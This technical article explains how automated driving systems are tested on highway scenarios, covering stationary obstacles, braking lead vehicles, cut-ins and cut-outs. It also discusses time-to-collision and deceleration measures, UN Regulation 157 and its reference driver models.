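# Critical highway test scenarios for automated vehicles: stationary obstacles, braking lead vehicles and blocked lanes

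## The parts of a driving scenario

An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while it is active, including steering, accelerating, braking and monitoring traffic. Driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control, needs constant human supervision. Highways suit an early ADS because they have no pedestrians, oncoming traffic or junctions. Much of the remaining danger is directly ahead of the vehicle, at high speed. Developers and regulators test for it with a small set of situations: a vehicle or object is stationary in the lane; the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a stopped one; the vehicle ahead brakes; or two vehicles ahead occupy adjacent lanes, so the automated vehicle cannot easily avoid them by changing lane.

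A driving scenario consists of the road, the other vehicles and what they do. The vehicle under test is the ego vehicle, and the vehicle directly ahead of it in its lane is the lead vehicle. Much of this testing is based on the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), or R157, under which authorities approve automated lane keeping systems for motorways.

### Why mileage is not enough

Driving long distances is, on its own, a poor test of an ADS. According to *Traffic Safety Facts 2015 Data* (2020), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), 1.12 people died for every 100 million vehicle miles travelled on US roads in 2015, or one for about every 144 million km. A fleet of 100 test cars, each driving 100,000 km a year, would need more than 14 years to cover that distance once, and the one or two deaths it might record, or none, would be too few to estimate a death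 rate. The same figures imply a police-reported crash roughly every 800,000 km, but those include crashes of every type on every kind of road. For most of the distance, a test car holds its lane behind a vehicle that does nothing unusual, which reveals very little about what happens when the vehicle ahead behaves unexpectedly.

Developers therefore stage the dangerous moments. SafeTRANS (2019), a German network for transport safety, concluded from a workshop that test driving alone cannot assure the quality of highly automated vehicles, and that much of the testing has to rely on simulation and scenarios. Mcity (2019), the University of Michigan's centre for automated vehicles, proposed combining the situations behind the most common crashes, a check of everyday competence, and corner cases that push a system to its limits. An international standard, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated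 driving systems*, now gives guidance on scenario-based safety evaluation during product development, specifically for limited-access highways. Open-road driving still has a role because it turns up situations that nobody thought to list.

### From a sentence to a test

A scenario described only as "the lead vehicle brakes" cannot be run on a test track until someone specifies the speed, how hard the vehicle brakes and the distance. *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements Used to Define Driving Scenarios* (Rao, Deosthale and colleagues, 2021), a report for NHTSA, uses three levels of detail that are now common in the field.

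A functional scenario describes a situation in plain language. For example, the ego vehicle follows a lead vehicle in the same lane, and the lead vehicle slows down. The description does not specify speeds, weather or road shape.

A logical scenario adds the variables and a range for each. For their rear-end case, Rao and colleagues suggest ranges that include a lead-vehicle speed of 0 to 129 km/h, a deceleration of 0 to 1.5 g (g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s²), a distance of 1 to 100 m when braking starts, one to three lanes, and a friction coefficient between tyre and road of 0.1 to 1. They offer these ranges as a starting point. Many combinations of values are physically impossible and need to be removed. For example, a car on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.1 can brake at about 0.1 g at most.

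A concrete scenario fixes one value for each variable, which makes the test repeatable. In an older NHTSA test of automatic emergency braking, for example, both vehicles travel at 56.3 km/h (35 mph) on a straight road with no other traffic, and the lead vehicle brakes at 0.3 g when the gap is 13.8 m. The test ends on contact, or one second after the gap has reached its minimum. A later section covers how to choose concrete scenarios from the ranges of values, and how many to choose.

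This example is difficult to apply to an ADS. In the original test a human driver holds the 13.8 m gap, but an ADS chooses its own, and R157 would require it to keep about 24 m at that speed. The ADS might also change lane instead of braking, in which case the original pass mark would no longer apply. Rao and colleagues accept both consequences and prescribe nothing about the ego vehicle's behaviour, arguing that a test that told the ADS how to drive would show only that it can follow instructions.

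Their scheme has a gap too. It describes the "ground truth" (where everything really is) but leaves out sensing and perception. That is reasonable for a lead vehicle that the system has been tracking for minutes, but much less so for a stationary object on a motorway, where the hard part may be noticing it at all.

### Headway, time to collision and stopping distance

Two measures of time describe how close one vehicle is to another. Headway is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's own speed: the time it needs to reach the place where the rear of the vehicle ahead is now. Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, the difference between the two speeds. Take an ego vehicle at 130 km/h, 70 m behind a truck doing 80 km/h. Its headway is 1.9 s. The closing speed is 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, so the TTC is 5.0 s. If the truck were standing still, the closing speed would equal the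 ego vehicle's speed and both measures would be 1.9 s. (Some documents, including the NHTSA test above, also use "headway" for a distance in metres. Here it is always a time.)

In the braking example, the initial headway is 0.88 s. TTC is undefined at that instant because both vehicles are travelling at the same speed. If the ego vehicle does not react, the gap is 12.3 m and the TTC 4.2 s after one second, and 7.9 m and 1.3 s after two seconds. The vehicles collide 3.1 s after the braking began, sooner than either TTC value implies, because the calculation assumes a constant closing speed and the lead vehicle is still slowing.

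Lane changes can alter these numbers abruptly. In a cut-in, another vehicle moves into the ego vehicle's lane ahead of it, reducing a comfortable headway to a short one within a second or two. In a cut-out, the lead vehicle leaves the lane, and the ego vehicle suddenly has to react to whatever was in front of that vehicle.

Whether the ego vehicle can stop in time depends on its stopping distance, which has two parts. During the reaction time t the vehicle continues at its initial speed v and covers v × t. Then it brakes at a constant deceleration a. It takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so the braking distance is v²/2a. Together:

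stopping distance = v × t + v²/2a

R157 describes two simulated drivers that authorities can use to judge which collisions are avoidable. One has a reaction time of 0.75 s, a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s² and a comfortable deceleration of 4 m/s². These values give the distances below.

| Speed | Reaction distance | Braking distance at 6 m/s² | Stopping distance at 6 m/s² | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² |
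|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) | 12.5 m | 23.1 m | 35.6 m | 47.2 m |
| 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) | 27.1 m | 108.7 m | 135.8 m | 190.1 m |

The higher speed is a little over twice the lower one, but the braking distance is 4.7 times as long because it grows with the square of speed. These figures slightly understate the braking distance because brakes need time to build up force. At the rate assumed for this driver in the regulation, the delay adds about 4 m at 60 km/h and 8.5 m at 130 km/h.

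At 60 km/h the regulation allows a car to follow at a headway of 1.6 s, or 26.7 m, which is about 9 m less than the car needs to stop. This gap is normally enough because the vehicle ahead also travels some distance while braking. Stationary obstacles should be tested separately because they don't provide that extra distance.

### Where the scenario types came from

The list of situations comes from efforts to classify crashes by human drivers, originally to support the development of driver assistance. In the 1990s General Motors drew up a set from 1991 national data and police reports from Michigan and North Carolina. The company started with 100 crash descriptions, each representing about one percent of the crash problem, and merged similar ones to leave 44. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007) combined this set with one from the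 US Department of Transportation. The resulting list has 37 pre-crash scenarios, each defined by how the vehicles were moving and the event that made the crash imminent. It covers about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2004 that involved at least one light vehicle. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) revised the list to 36 scenarios. Nine groups of these scenarios account for 94% of fatal light-vehicle crashes and 89% of all police-reported ones.

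Rear-end crashes are a large group in both versions of the list. The 2004 shares below come from Najm and colleagues. The later shares come from Rao and colleagues, who used the revised list and counted crashes in which a light vehicle made the critical move, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Rear-end scenario | Share of crashes, 2004 | Share of crashes, 2011–2015 |
|---|---|---|
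| Lead vehicle stopped | 16.4% | 18.6% |
| Lead vehicle decelerating | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| Lead vehicle moving at a lower constant speed | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Following vehicle making a manoeuvre | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Lead vehicle accelerating | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Together | 28.9% | 31.1% |

These shares cover all roads, and many of the stopped vehicles were waiting at a light or slowing to turn, so the figures can't be taken as shares for a motorway. The top two rows are also not sharply distinct. Najm and colleagues found that in about half of the two-vehicle crashes with a stopped lead vehicle, that vehicle had first braked to a halt and the follower hit it afterwards. A crash type's share of crashes also doesn't match its share of harm. In 2004, crashes into a stopped lead vehicle were 16.4% of the total but caused 8.7% of the "functional years lost", a measure of life and ability lost to injury. Simple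 loss of control accounted for 8.9% of crashes and 17.3% of those years.

The speed in a scenario and the type of vehicle in front also affect how many real crashes it represents. Kidd (2022), in *Improving the safety relevance of front crash prevention testing programs*, examined US rear-end crashes from 2016 to 2019 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Tests of automatic emergency braking at the time mostly resembled a car driving straight into a stopped or braking vehicle on a road with a limit of 40 km/h or less. Such crashes made up 3% of the total, while the same collision on roads with limits of 56 to 72 km/h made up 36%. The usual test target was a passenger car, but the vehicle in front was a medium or heavy truck in 32% of the fatal crashes and a motorcycle in 11%.

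One of the General Motors stories describes a cut-out crash, in which the middle of three cars in a lane pulls out at the last moment and the rearmost hits the foremost. Neither of the later lists has an entry for it. Such a crash presumably counts as "lead vehicle stopped", so the national statistics don't show how common it is.

Crash records also show only where humans fail. Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018), in *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, another NHTSA report, started from what an ADS has to do. They describe a test along four dimensions:

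- the manoeuvre, such as following a vehicle
- the operational design domain, meaning the road type, speed, weather and traffic for which the developer designed the system
- the objects and events that the system must detect and respond to
- its behaviour when something in it fails

For a braking lead vehicle, the last of these might mean losing a radar sensor just as the brake lights come on, a case that no table of crashes by human drivers includes. Thorn and colleagues divide the testing among simulation, closed tracks and open roads.

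Rao and colleagues drew on both traditions to pick five example scenarios: a rear-end conflict (31% of crashes), a lead vehicle changing lane (12%), an encounter with a pedestrian, cyclist or animal (7%), crossing paths at a junction (20%), and a highway merge. The merge has no crash share because it came from lists of skills an ADS should have. They chose varied scenarios to find out what a scenario description must contain, and they state that the five are neither necessary nor sufficient for judging safety. They also point out that nobody knew whether an ADS would crash in the same situations as people do.

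### The scenarios in R157

R157 is narrower, and it is binding on manufacturers in the countries that apply it. It governs type approval, the certificate a vehicle model needs before sale, for automated lane keeping systems in vehicles with at least four wheels that carry passengers or goods. Once the driver switches it on, such a system keeps the vehicle in its lane for long periods without further input. It may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. When the system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it reduces the risk itself, usually by stopping the vehicle.

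The regulation originally capped the speed at 60 km/h, which in effect limited systems to traffic jams. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes on its own when the driver fails to take over. The higher cap brought the longer stopping distances in the table above within the regulation's scope.

An active system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To give the phrase some content, an annex sets out three critical scenarios and compares the system with a simulated competent and careful driver:

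- **Cut-in:** another vehicle suddenly moves in ahead of the ego vehicle.
- **Cut-out:** the lead vehicle suddenly leaves the lane, with a stationary obstacle beyond it.
- **Deceleration:** the lead vehicle suddenly brakes.

Each is a logical scenario, as defined above, with variables such as the initial speeds, the gaps, the sideways speed of a lane change and the braking strength.

For cut-ins the regulation also contains an explicit limit. If the other vehicle keeps a constant, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s, the system must avoid a collision whenever

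TTC > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

at the moment the intruding front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The fraction comes from the braking formula: shedding a closing speed v at 6 m/s² takes v²/12 metres, and dividing by v turns that distance into a TTC of v/12 seconds. The other 0.35 s leaves room for delay. With the ego vehicle at 60 km/h and the intruder at 40 km/h, the limit is 0.81 s, a gap of only 4.5 m.

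The blocked lane is separate from the three scenarios and has its own track test. R157 requires the system to stop before hitting a stationary vehicle, a person standing still or anything else that blocks the lane. This requirement applies up to the system's maximum operational speed, which depends on how far away the sensors can reliably detect objects in the current conditions. With the same reaction time and braking as before, a system that recognises a stopped car only from 100 m away would have to stay below about 110 km/h.

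## What makes a situation critical

Engineers call a situation "critical" in at least four senses: a crash will soon follow unless someone acts; any driver, human or automated, would struggle with it; a particular system has failed in it; or a crash would be severe. A situation can be critical in some of these senses but not others. A stopped car in clear view 300 m ahead is easy to avoid, yet a system that does not recognise it will hit it at full speed. Two cars in a queue can be a second from touching with almost no danger of anyone being hurt.

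Ponn, Breitfuß and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Challenging Highway-Scenarios for the Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, found that "critical" and "challenging" were used loosely and proposed a distinction. They use "critical" for how the test vehicle fared, which is known only after the test and differs between systems. "Challenging" describes the scenario itself, before any system has driven it. Other papers don't follow this distinction. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, defines a critical scenario by its potential for harm, which combines probability and severity. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021), a review of more than 35 measures, defines criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues. Most formulas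 in use capture only part of that risk, usually how soon a crash would happen or how much braking would prevent it.

### Three cases at 120 km/h

Three simple cases show how much results differ between the common measures. In each, the ego vehicle travels at 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) on a straight, dry road.

- Close following: a car 16.7 m ahead is driving at the same speed.
- Stopped car: a car is standing in the lane 150 m ahead.
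- Slow approach: a car 4.2 m ahead is driving 5 km/h slower.

Besides headway and TTC, the usual measure is required deceleration, the constant braking that would just avoid contact. (The literature also calls it the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, or DRAC.) It is the braking-distance formula solved for the deceleration:

required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

This assumes that the brakes act at once. During a reaction time t the gap shrinks by closing speed × t, which leaves less room:

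required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × (gap − closing speed × t))

If the gap closes completely during the reaction time, the vehicles collide before braking begins. Both formulas also assume that the vehicle ahead keeps its speed. If that vehicle is braking, its deceleration is added to the result of the first formula, provided it is still moving when the two vehicles are closest.

The brake threat number compares this demand with what the vehicle can deliver:

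brake threat number = required deceleration / available deceleration

At a value of 1 or above, braking alone cannot prevent the crash. The table uses a reaction time of 0.75 s and an available deceleration of 6 m/s², as for the R157 driver described earlier.

| Measure | Close following | Stopped car | Slow approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headway | 0.5 s | 4.5 s | 0.13 s |
| TTC | infinite | 4.5 s | 3.0 s |
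| Required deceleration, no reaction time | 0 | 3.7 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² |
| Required deceleration, with reaction time | 0 | 4.4 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² |
| Brake threat number, no reaction time | 0 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Brake threat number, with reaction time | 0 | 0.74 | 0.05 |

The slow approach is the most dangerous of the three situations when measured by headway or time to collision (TTC). The least dangerous is the stopped car by headway and close following by TTC. When measured by required deceleration, however, the stopped car is by far the most dangerous.

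### What each measure leaves out

Close following scores as perfectly safe on every measure except headway, because the other measures project the present motion forward, with neither vehicle braking. If the car ahead brakes to a halt at 6 m/s², it stops in 92.6 m. The ego vehicle has that distance plus the gap, 109.3 m in all, but travels 25 m while reacting, so it would have to brake at 6.6 m/s² to avoid a collision. If it can brake at only 6 m/s², it hits the other car after about four seconds, at a speed difference of 16 km/h. Zhang and colleagues give driving a short distance behind another vehicle on a highway as an example of a "safety-critical operational situation", in which a fault such as a missed detection is very likely to end in harm.

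In the slow approach, TTC is shorter than for the stopped car, although lifting off the accelerator would probably be enough to avoid contact. The required deceleration is therefore low, but this indicates low risk only while the car ahead keeps its speed. If that car braked at 6 m/s², the two would collide one second later, a quarter of a second after the ego vehicle's brakes came on.

Deceleration to safety time, a variant in the review by Westhofen and colleagues, adds a safety margin by subtracting from the gap the distance that the vehicle ahead covers in a chosen safety time. With a safety time of 1 s, the gap in the slow approach is 4.2 m minus 31.9 m, and the negative result correctly indicates that the ego vehicle is already too close. The gap is also negative in close following, but the formula still returns zero because the closing speed in its numerator is zero. Headway does not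 account for closing speed either, so the same 4.5 s can be generous behind a moving car but much less comfortable when the car ahead is stationary.

In the stopped-car scenario, the available braking is uncertain. On a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car can brake at about 3.9 m/s². The required deceleration is unchanged, but the brake threat number rises from 0.62 to 0.94, or to 1.13 if reaction time is included. *PRISMA* (2023), a paper on deriving probabilistic safety measures, argues that required deceleration is not a measure of risk until it is compared with braking capacity. The crash potential index, another measure in Westhofen and colleagues' review, treats this capacity as uncertain and averages over the whole scenario the probability that it will be insufficient.

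None of these measures includes steering. If the ego vehicle and a stopped car are both 1.9 m wide and centred in the lane, the ego vehicle must move 1.9 m sideways within 4.5 s to pass. This requires a constant lateral acceleration of 2 × 1.9 / 4.5² = 0.19 m/s², about a twentieth of the braking deceleration required, not counting the steering needed to straighten up afterwards. The stopped car is therefore very easy to handle if the next lane is free but quite demanding if it isn't, so some researchers measure the remaining free space instead.

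Severity is missing as well. Crash researchers usually estimate it from the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact, which for two cars of equal mass is half the closing speed. Westhofen and colleagues cite a model by Joksch in which the probability of a fatality is roughly

(speed change / 31.74 m/s)⁴

An ego vehicle that hit the stopped car without braking would undergo a speed change of 16.7 m/s, which gives an estimated fatality probability of 7.6%. In the slow approach, the probability is about one in four million. Severity depends strongly on mass. If the obstacle were a 40-tonne truck and the ego vehicle weighed 1.5 tonnes, the speed change would be 32.1 m/s and the formula would give a probability slightly above one. This value can't be taken literally, but it indicates a very high risk of death. Severity also depends on the system. An ego vehicle that recognised the stopped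 car only from 80 m away, and then reacted and braked as above, would still hit it at 76 km/h, but the estimated fatality probability would drop to 1.3%.

### Thresholds

In terms of TTC, the first formula for required deceleration becomes

required deceleration = closing speed / (2 × TTC)

No single time-to-collision (TTC) threshold works at every closing speed, because the braking required at a given TTC rises with closing speed. *NsBM-GAT* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, gives 1.5 s as the common threshold. At a closing speed of 5 km/h, a TTC of 1.5 s requires braking at less than 0.5 m/s². At 120 km/h it requires 11.1 m/s², more than ordinary road tyres can usually provide, so an alarm set to 1.5 s would sound for a stopped car only when braking could no longer prevent the crash. If 6 m/s² of braking is available, 1.5 s is the exact limit for avoiding a crash only at a closing speed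 of 65 km/h. R157's cut-in rule avoids this problem because its TTC limit rises with closing speed.

The same paper gives 3.5 m/s² as the typical limit for required deceleration. By that limit the stopped car is critical at 150 m, although its TTC is still well above the critical threshold. Thresholds also differ between papers. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of driving scenarios generated with language models, counts a TTC below 0.5 s as unsafe and one below 1.0 s as a near miss. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) finds no agreement on what a TTC between 1.0 and 2.5 s means for collision risk, and notes that a great many events below 1.5 s end safely. It concludes that such measures can rank situations by severity but cannot quantify absolute risk.

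A scenario also lasts several seconds, so analysts have to reduce a series of values to one. The lowest TTC is a common choice, but it doesn't distinguish a brief dip from a long period at the same low value. Two alternatives are the total time that TTC is below a threshold and the area between the threshold and the TTC curve during that time. Westhofen and colleagues see no basis yet for calling any of these best.

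How much false alarms matter depends on the purpose. Someone searching recordings for possible test cases can accept many harmless ones and discard them later, but a pass mark would be useless if safe driving failed it. Westhofen and colleagues recommend choosing measures to suit the application and combining several. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which covers work up to October 2025, found that researchers still had no standard metrics for the quality and relevance of test scenarios.

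Some researchers use extreme value theory to estimate the probability of a crash from near misses. They fit a statistical distribution to the most dangerous values recorded, such as the lowest TTCs, and extend it to the point of collision. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes recent work that did this with data from automated vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution where there are few or no observations, and *Simulating the Unseen* calls this assumption hard to verify.

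### Tests against real crashes

The most direct way to check a measure of criticality is to test whether it separates situations that ended in a crash from those that did not. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 658 reconstructed crashes with 40,417 conflicts that ended safely. The study calculated each measure every tenth of a second over the last three seconds. Each measure's score was the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe conflict, so guessing would score 0.5. Time to collision (TTC) and required deceleration both averaged 0.684.

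Cheng and colleagues' own measure, evasive acceleration, averaged 0.889. It is the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would keep the two road users apart. In one merging conflict, two versions of TTC reached their most critical values, 1.4 and 1.6 s, just as the conflict was resolving, when an evasive acceleration of only 0.07 m/s² would have been enough to avoid a collision. When they set every measure's threshold to flag 1% of the safe conflicts, evasive acceleration gave a median warning of 1.2 s before the crash, compared with 0.4 s for TTC and 0.3 s for required deceleration.

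These results probably make TTC look worse than it is on a motorway. The data include junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, and one-dimensional TTC hardly applies to vehicles on crossing paths. Even 0.1 s before impact, the one-dimensional version carried only 31% of the available information about the outcome, while a two-dimensional version carried 97%. In a separate comparison using the last two seconds before the crash, evasive acceleration led the two-dimensional version by much less, scoring 0.875 against 0.795. The crashes and the safe conflicts also came from different databases, so some of the measured difference between them may reflect how and where each was recorded. Three seconds before impact, even evasive acceleration scored only about 0.69.

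Evasive acceleration also doesn't settle which of the three cases at 120 km/h is most critical. Close following scores zero by definition, because the vehicles stay apart if neither changes its motion. The stopped car and the slow approach both score about 0.2 m/s², the first for steering and the second for braking. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they treat accelerating in every direction as equally easy, consider only two road users at a time and leave out severity. The first two simplifications are serious for a stopped car with traffic in the next lane.

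*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether risk measures that work on one set of crashes also work on another. It used data from 100-Car and SHRP2, two American studies that recorded ordinary people's driving. The table gives the share of safe sequences that raised no alarm, averaged over settings that caught at least 90% of the dangerous ones.

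| Measure | 100-Car | SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 80.1% | 52.0% |
| Time advantage (predicted time between two road users passing the same point) | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Emergency index (based on the evasive action needed) | 83.9% | 45.0% |
| Learned model of normal spacing | 82.8% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues' learned score | 97.1% | 85.9% |

The first three are fixed formulas that were not trained on the 100-Car data, so overfitting cannot explain their decline. A more likely reason is that the 100-Car set mixed crashes with near-crashes, while the SHRP2 test used only crashes. If so, a measure that recognises near-crashes well may be much worse at recognising crashes, which is a problem because researchers study near-crashes mainly to learn about crashes. The 100-Car sample was small, though, with 180 dangerous sequences and 129 safe ones.

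*Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) presents the model of normal spacing, which learns how much room drivers usually leave in given conditions and scores an unusually tight gap as risky. This needs no crash data, but Li and colleagues object that a rare arrangement of vehicles can be quite safe and a common one hazardous. For example, close following is hazardous, but a headway of 0.5 s may not be rare on a busy motorway. Li and colleagues' own model learns from pairs of moments instead. It assumes that a moment nearer the impact is more dangerous than an earlier one, that a moment from a conflict is more dangerous than one from normal driving, and that shrinking the gap makes any moment more dangerous.

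### Difficulty as people judge it

Ponn and colleagues built a score for how hard a scenario seems to a person, which physical measures don't show. The score uses 13 attributes, including the number of vehicles nearby, how predictable they are and how much of the road they hide. The researchers asked 25 specialists how important each attribute was, then had 20 of them rate videos of 20 highway scenes. The two sets of answers did not fully agree, so the final weights are a compromise. The number of nearby vehicles received a weight of 0.01 out of 1.

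The score is meant to be independent of the system under test, and in a sense it is, but it partly reflects how the human in the recording drove, because its attributes include the ego vehicle's headway and number of actions. Ponn and colleagues also assume, as they state, that complex scenes more often lead to dangerous ones.

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, combined a model of the risk a driver perceives with a physical estimate that includes kinetic energy. A neural network trained on the combined values separated hazardous from ordinary scenarios with a score of 0.792, where guessing gives 0.5. Because the training values came from formulas rather than from asking drivers, the result is stronger evidence that the combination is useful for screening recordings than of what people find risky.

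### An ego vehicle that never reacts

A simple method is to simulate an ego vehicle that holds its speed and lane, and to call a scenario critical if the vehicle crashes. This needs no driving system and gives every scenario a definite outcome, but it mostly measures whether a reaction is necessary and gives very little information about whether one would be difficult.

In the close-following example, an ego vehicle that never reacts hits the car ahead after 5.8 s if that car brakes at 1 m/s², and after 2.4 s if it brakes at 6 m/s². Both situations count as critical, but an ego vehicle with a reaction time of 0.75 s can avoid the first crash by braking at about 1 m/s². It cannot avoid the second, even by braking at its maximum of 6 m/s².

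Adding impact speed to the score does not fix this. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) scores a scenario by half the collision speed if there is a collision, and otherwise by the negative of the minimum distance. For an ego vehicle that drives at 120 km/h and never reacts, such a score would be 16.7 whether a stopped car is 150 m or 500 m ahead, even though braking at 1.1 m/s² is enough to avoid the crash from 500 m. A search algorithm that maximised this score could fill a test catalogue with fast, easily avoided crashes. The score also ranks every collision above every near miss, so a 5 km/h bump scores higher than passing a stationary truck at 120 km/h with 1 cm of clearance.

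Tests with an unresponsive ego vehicle also cannot reveal failures caused by the vehicle's reaction, such as braking for an object that isn't there or swerving out of its lane into a vehicle alongside.

Assuming that the ego vehicle does not react is useful as a first filter. Ponn and colleagues projected the ego vehicle's path forward to find road users that would force it to respond. In a set of drone recordings of highway traffic, 67,455 of 110,507 vehicles (about 61%) faced at least one such road user, although almost all of the recorded journeys, each along a 420 m stretch of road, were uneventful. Finding the few difficult situations requires simulating the ego vehicle's reaction, which means choosing how quickly and how well it responds.

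## Reference drivers and preventable collisions

R157 uses a simulated "competent and careful" human driver to determine which collisions are preventable. The authority or the manufacturer puts this driver in place of the automated system in a simulation with the same test parameters, such as the speeds, the gap and the sideways speed of the other car. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, it counts as preventable and the system should avoid it too. Otherwise, it counts as unpreventable.

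Some requirements in the United Nations text don't depend on the reference driver. The system must stop for a blocked lane, avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, and respect the cut-in limit given earlier. In other conditions, it must perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver could. An annex describes two such drivers, performance models 1 and 2, which "may be taken as guidance". Authorities can therefore choose between two models that give different results for many cut-ins.

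One example shows how they differ. The ego vehicle drives at 100 km/h in a lane 3.5 m wide. A car 25 m ahead in the next lane, driving at 60 km/h, moves sideways toward the ego lane at a steady 1 m/s. Both cars are 1.9 m wide and start in the middle of their lanes, so the sideways gap between them is 1.6 m. The closing speed is 40 km/h (11.1 m/s).

### Model 1: a driver who reacts

Model 1 can only brake, and it goes through the same steps every time.

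1. Cars wander a little in their lanes, so the driver ignores the other car until its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. In the example this takes 0.375 s.
2. The driver takes 0.4 s to judge the risk. By then the other car has moved 0.775 m and is about to touch the lane marking.
3. Another 0.75 s pass before braking starts, 1.525 s after the car began to move over. The gap has shrunk to 8.1 m.
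4. The braking force builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

That is too late, and the ego vehicle hits the other car at a closing speed of about 25 km/h. Under model 1, this collision is therefore unpreventable. The driver would have needed a starting gap of about 28 m to avoid it.

In a cut-in, the driver brakes only if the time to collision (TTC) is also below 2 s. In a cut-out, the 0.4 s period starts when the lead vehicle leaves the same 0.375 m zone. Behind a braking vehicle, it starts when that vehicle's deceleration exceeds 5 m/s². Both cases assume an initial headway of 2 s. R157 also lists a slightly higher braking limit, 0.85 g, for when the ego vehicle and a cutting-in car fully overlap.

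The delays are the same however fast the other car moves sideways. If the other car moves at 1.8 m/s instead of 1 m/s, model 1 starts braking after 1.36 s, when the other car has already been in its path for almost half a second. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) points out that R157 gives no reasons for the constants, although a document from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association gives some background.

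### Model 2: a driver who anticipates

Model 2, the Fuzzy Safety Model, comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. Mattas, Albano and colleagues proposed it in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) because good drivers often anticipate danger and slow down gently before there is an emergency. The name refers to fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the gap is too short" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1.

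In a cut-in, the model first checks whether the paths will cross. It compares the time the other car needs to reach the ego vehicle's side with the time the ego vehicle needs to get completely past, plus a margin of 0.1 s. If the ego vehicle will be past first, the model does not react. In the example, the other car needs 1.6 s and the ego vehicle needs about 3.1 s, assuming both cars are 4.5 m long, so there is a risk from the start.

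The model then rates the gap in two ways. The proactive measure (PFS) asks what would happen if the other vehicle suddenly braked at its maximum of 7 m/s². With v for the ego vehicle's speed and V for the other vehicle's, both in m/s, it uses two distances:

comfortable distance = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 4) − V²/(2 × 7) + 2 m

minimum distance = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 6) − V²/(2 × 7)

The comfortable and minimum distances are calculated like the earlier stopping distances, with the same reaction time and the same comfortable and maximum braking, but minus the other vehicle's stopping distance. The PFS is 0 when the gap exceeds the comfortable distance by at least 2 m, and it rises linearly to 1 as the gap shrinks to 2 m more than the minimum distance. In the example, it starts to rise at 101 m and reaches 1 at 67 m, so it is 1 at 25 m.

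The critical measure (CFS) assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed. For an ego vehicle that is not yet braking, and a closing speed w, its two distances are:

upper distance = 0.75w + w²/(2 × 4)

lower distance = 0.75w + w²/(2 × 6)

The CFS is 0 above the upper distance, here 23.8 m, and 1 below the lower one, here 18.6 m. Once the ego vehicle is braking, the formulas take its present deceleration into account. The two measures together determine how hard the driver brakes:

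- If the CFS is 0, the deceleration is 4 × PFS, in m/s².
- If the CFS is above 0, the deceleration is 4 + 2 × CFS, in m/s².

The response starts 0.75 s later and builds up at the same rate as in model 1. In the example, model 2 requests a deceleration of 4 m/s² immediately and 6 m/s² within 0.6 s, as the gap closes. Its brakes come on after 0.75 s, about half the time model 1 takes, and it avoids the collision even though it never brakes as hard as model 1.

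| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the response to a cut-in | Other car more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | Paths predicted to cross and gap too short |
| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s | None |
| Time until braking starts | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Gentle braking | None | Up to 4 m/s² |
| Maximum braking | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Build-up of braking | 12.65 m/s³ | 12.65 m/s³ |

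The PFS also reflects the danger of close following, unlike most of the measures in the previous section. At 120 km/h, it is 1 when a car is 16.7 m behind another travelling at the same speed. It drops to 0 only at a gap of about 88 m, a headway of 2.7 s, compared with the 2 s assumed in model 1.

### Difficulty bands

Authorities also use the models to decide how hard a test is. For model 1, R157 sorts tests by the braking they demand:

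- "avoidable" if braking at less than 5 m/s² is enough
- "difficult" if it is not
- "unavoidable" if even 7.6 m/s² is not enough

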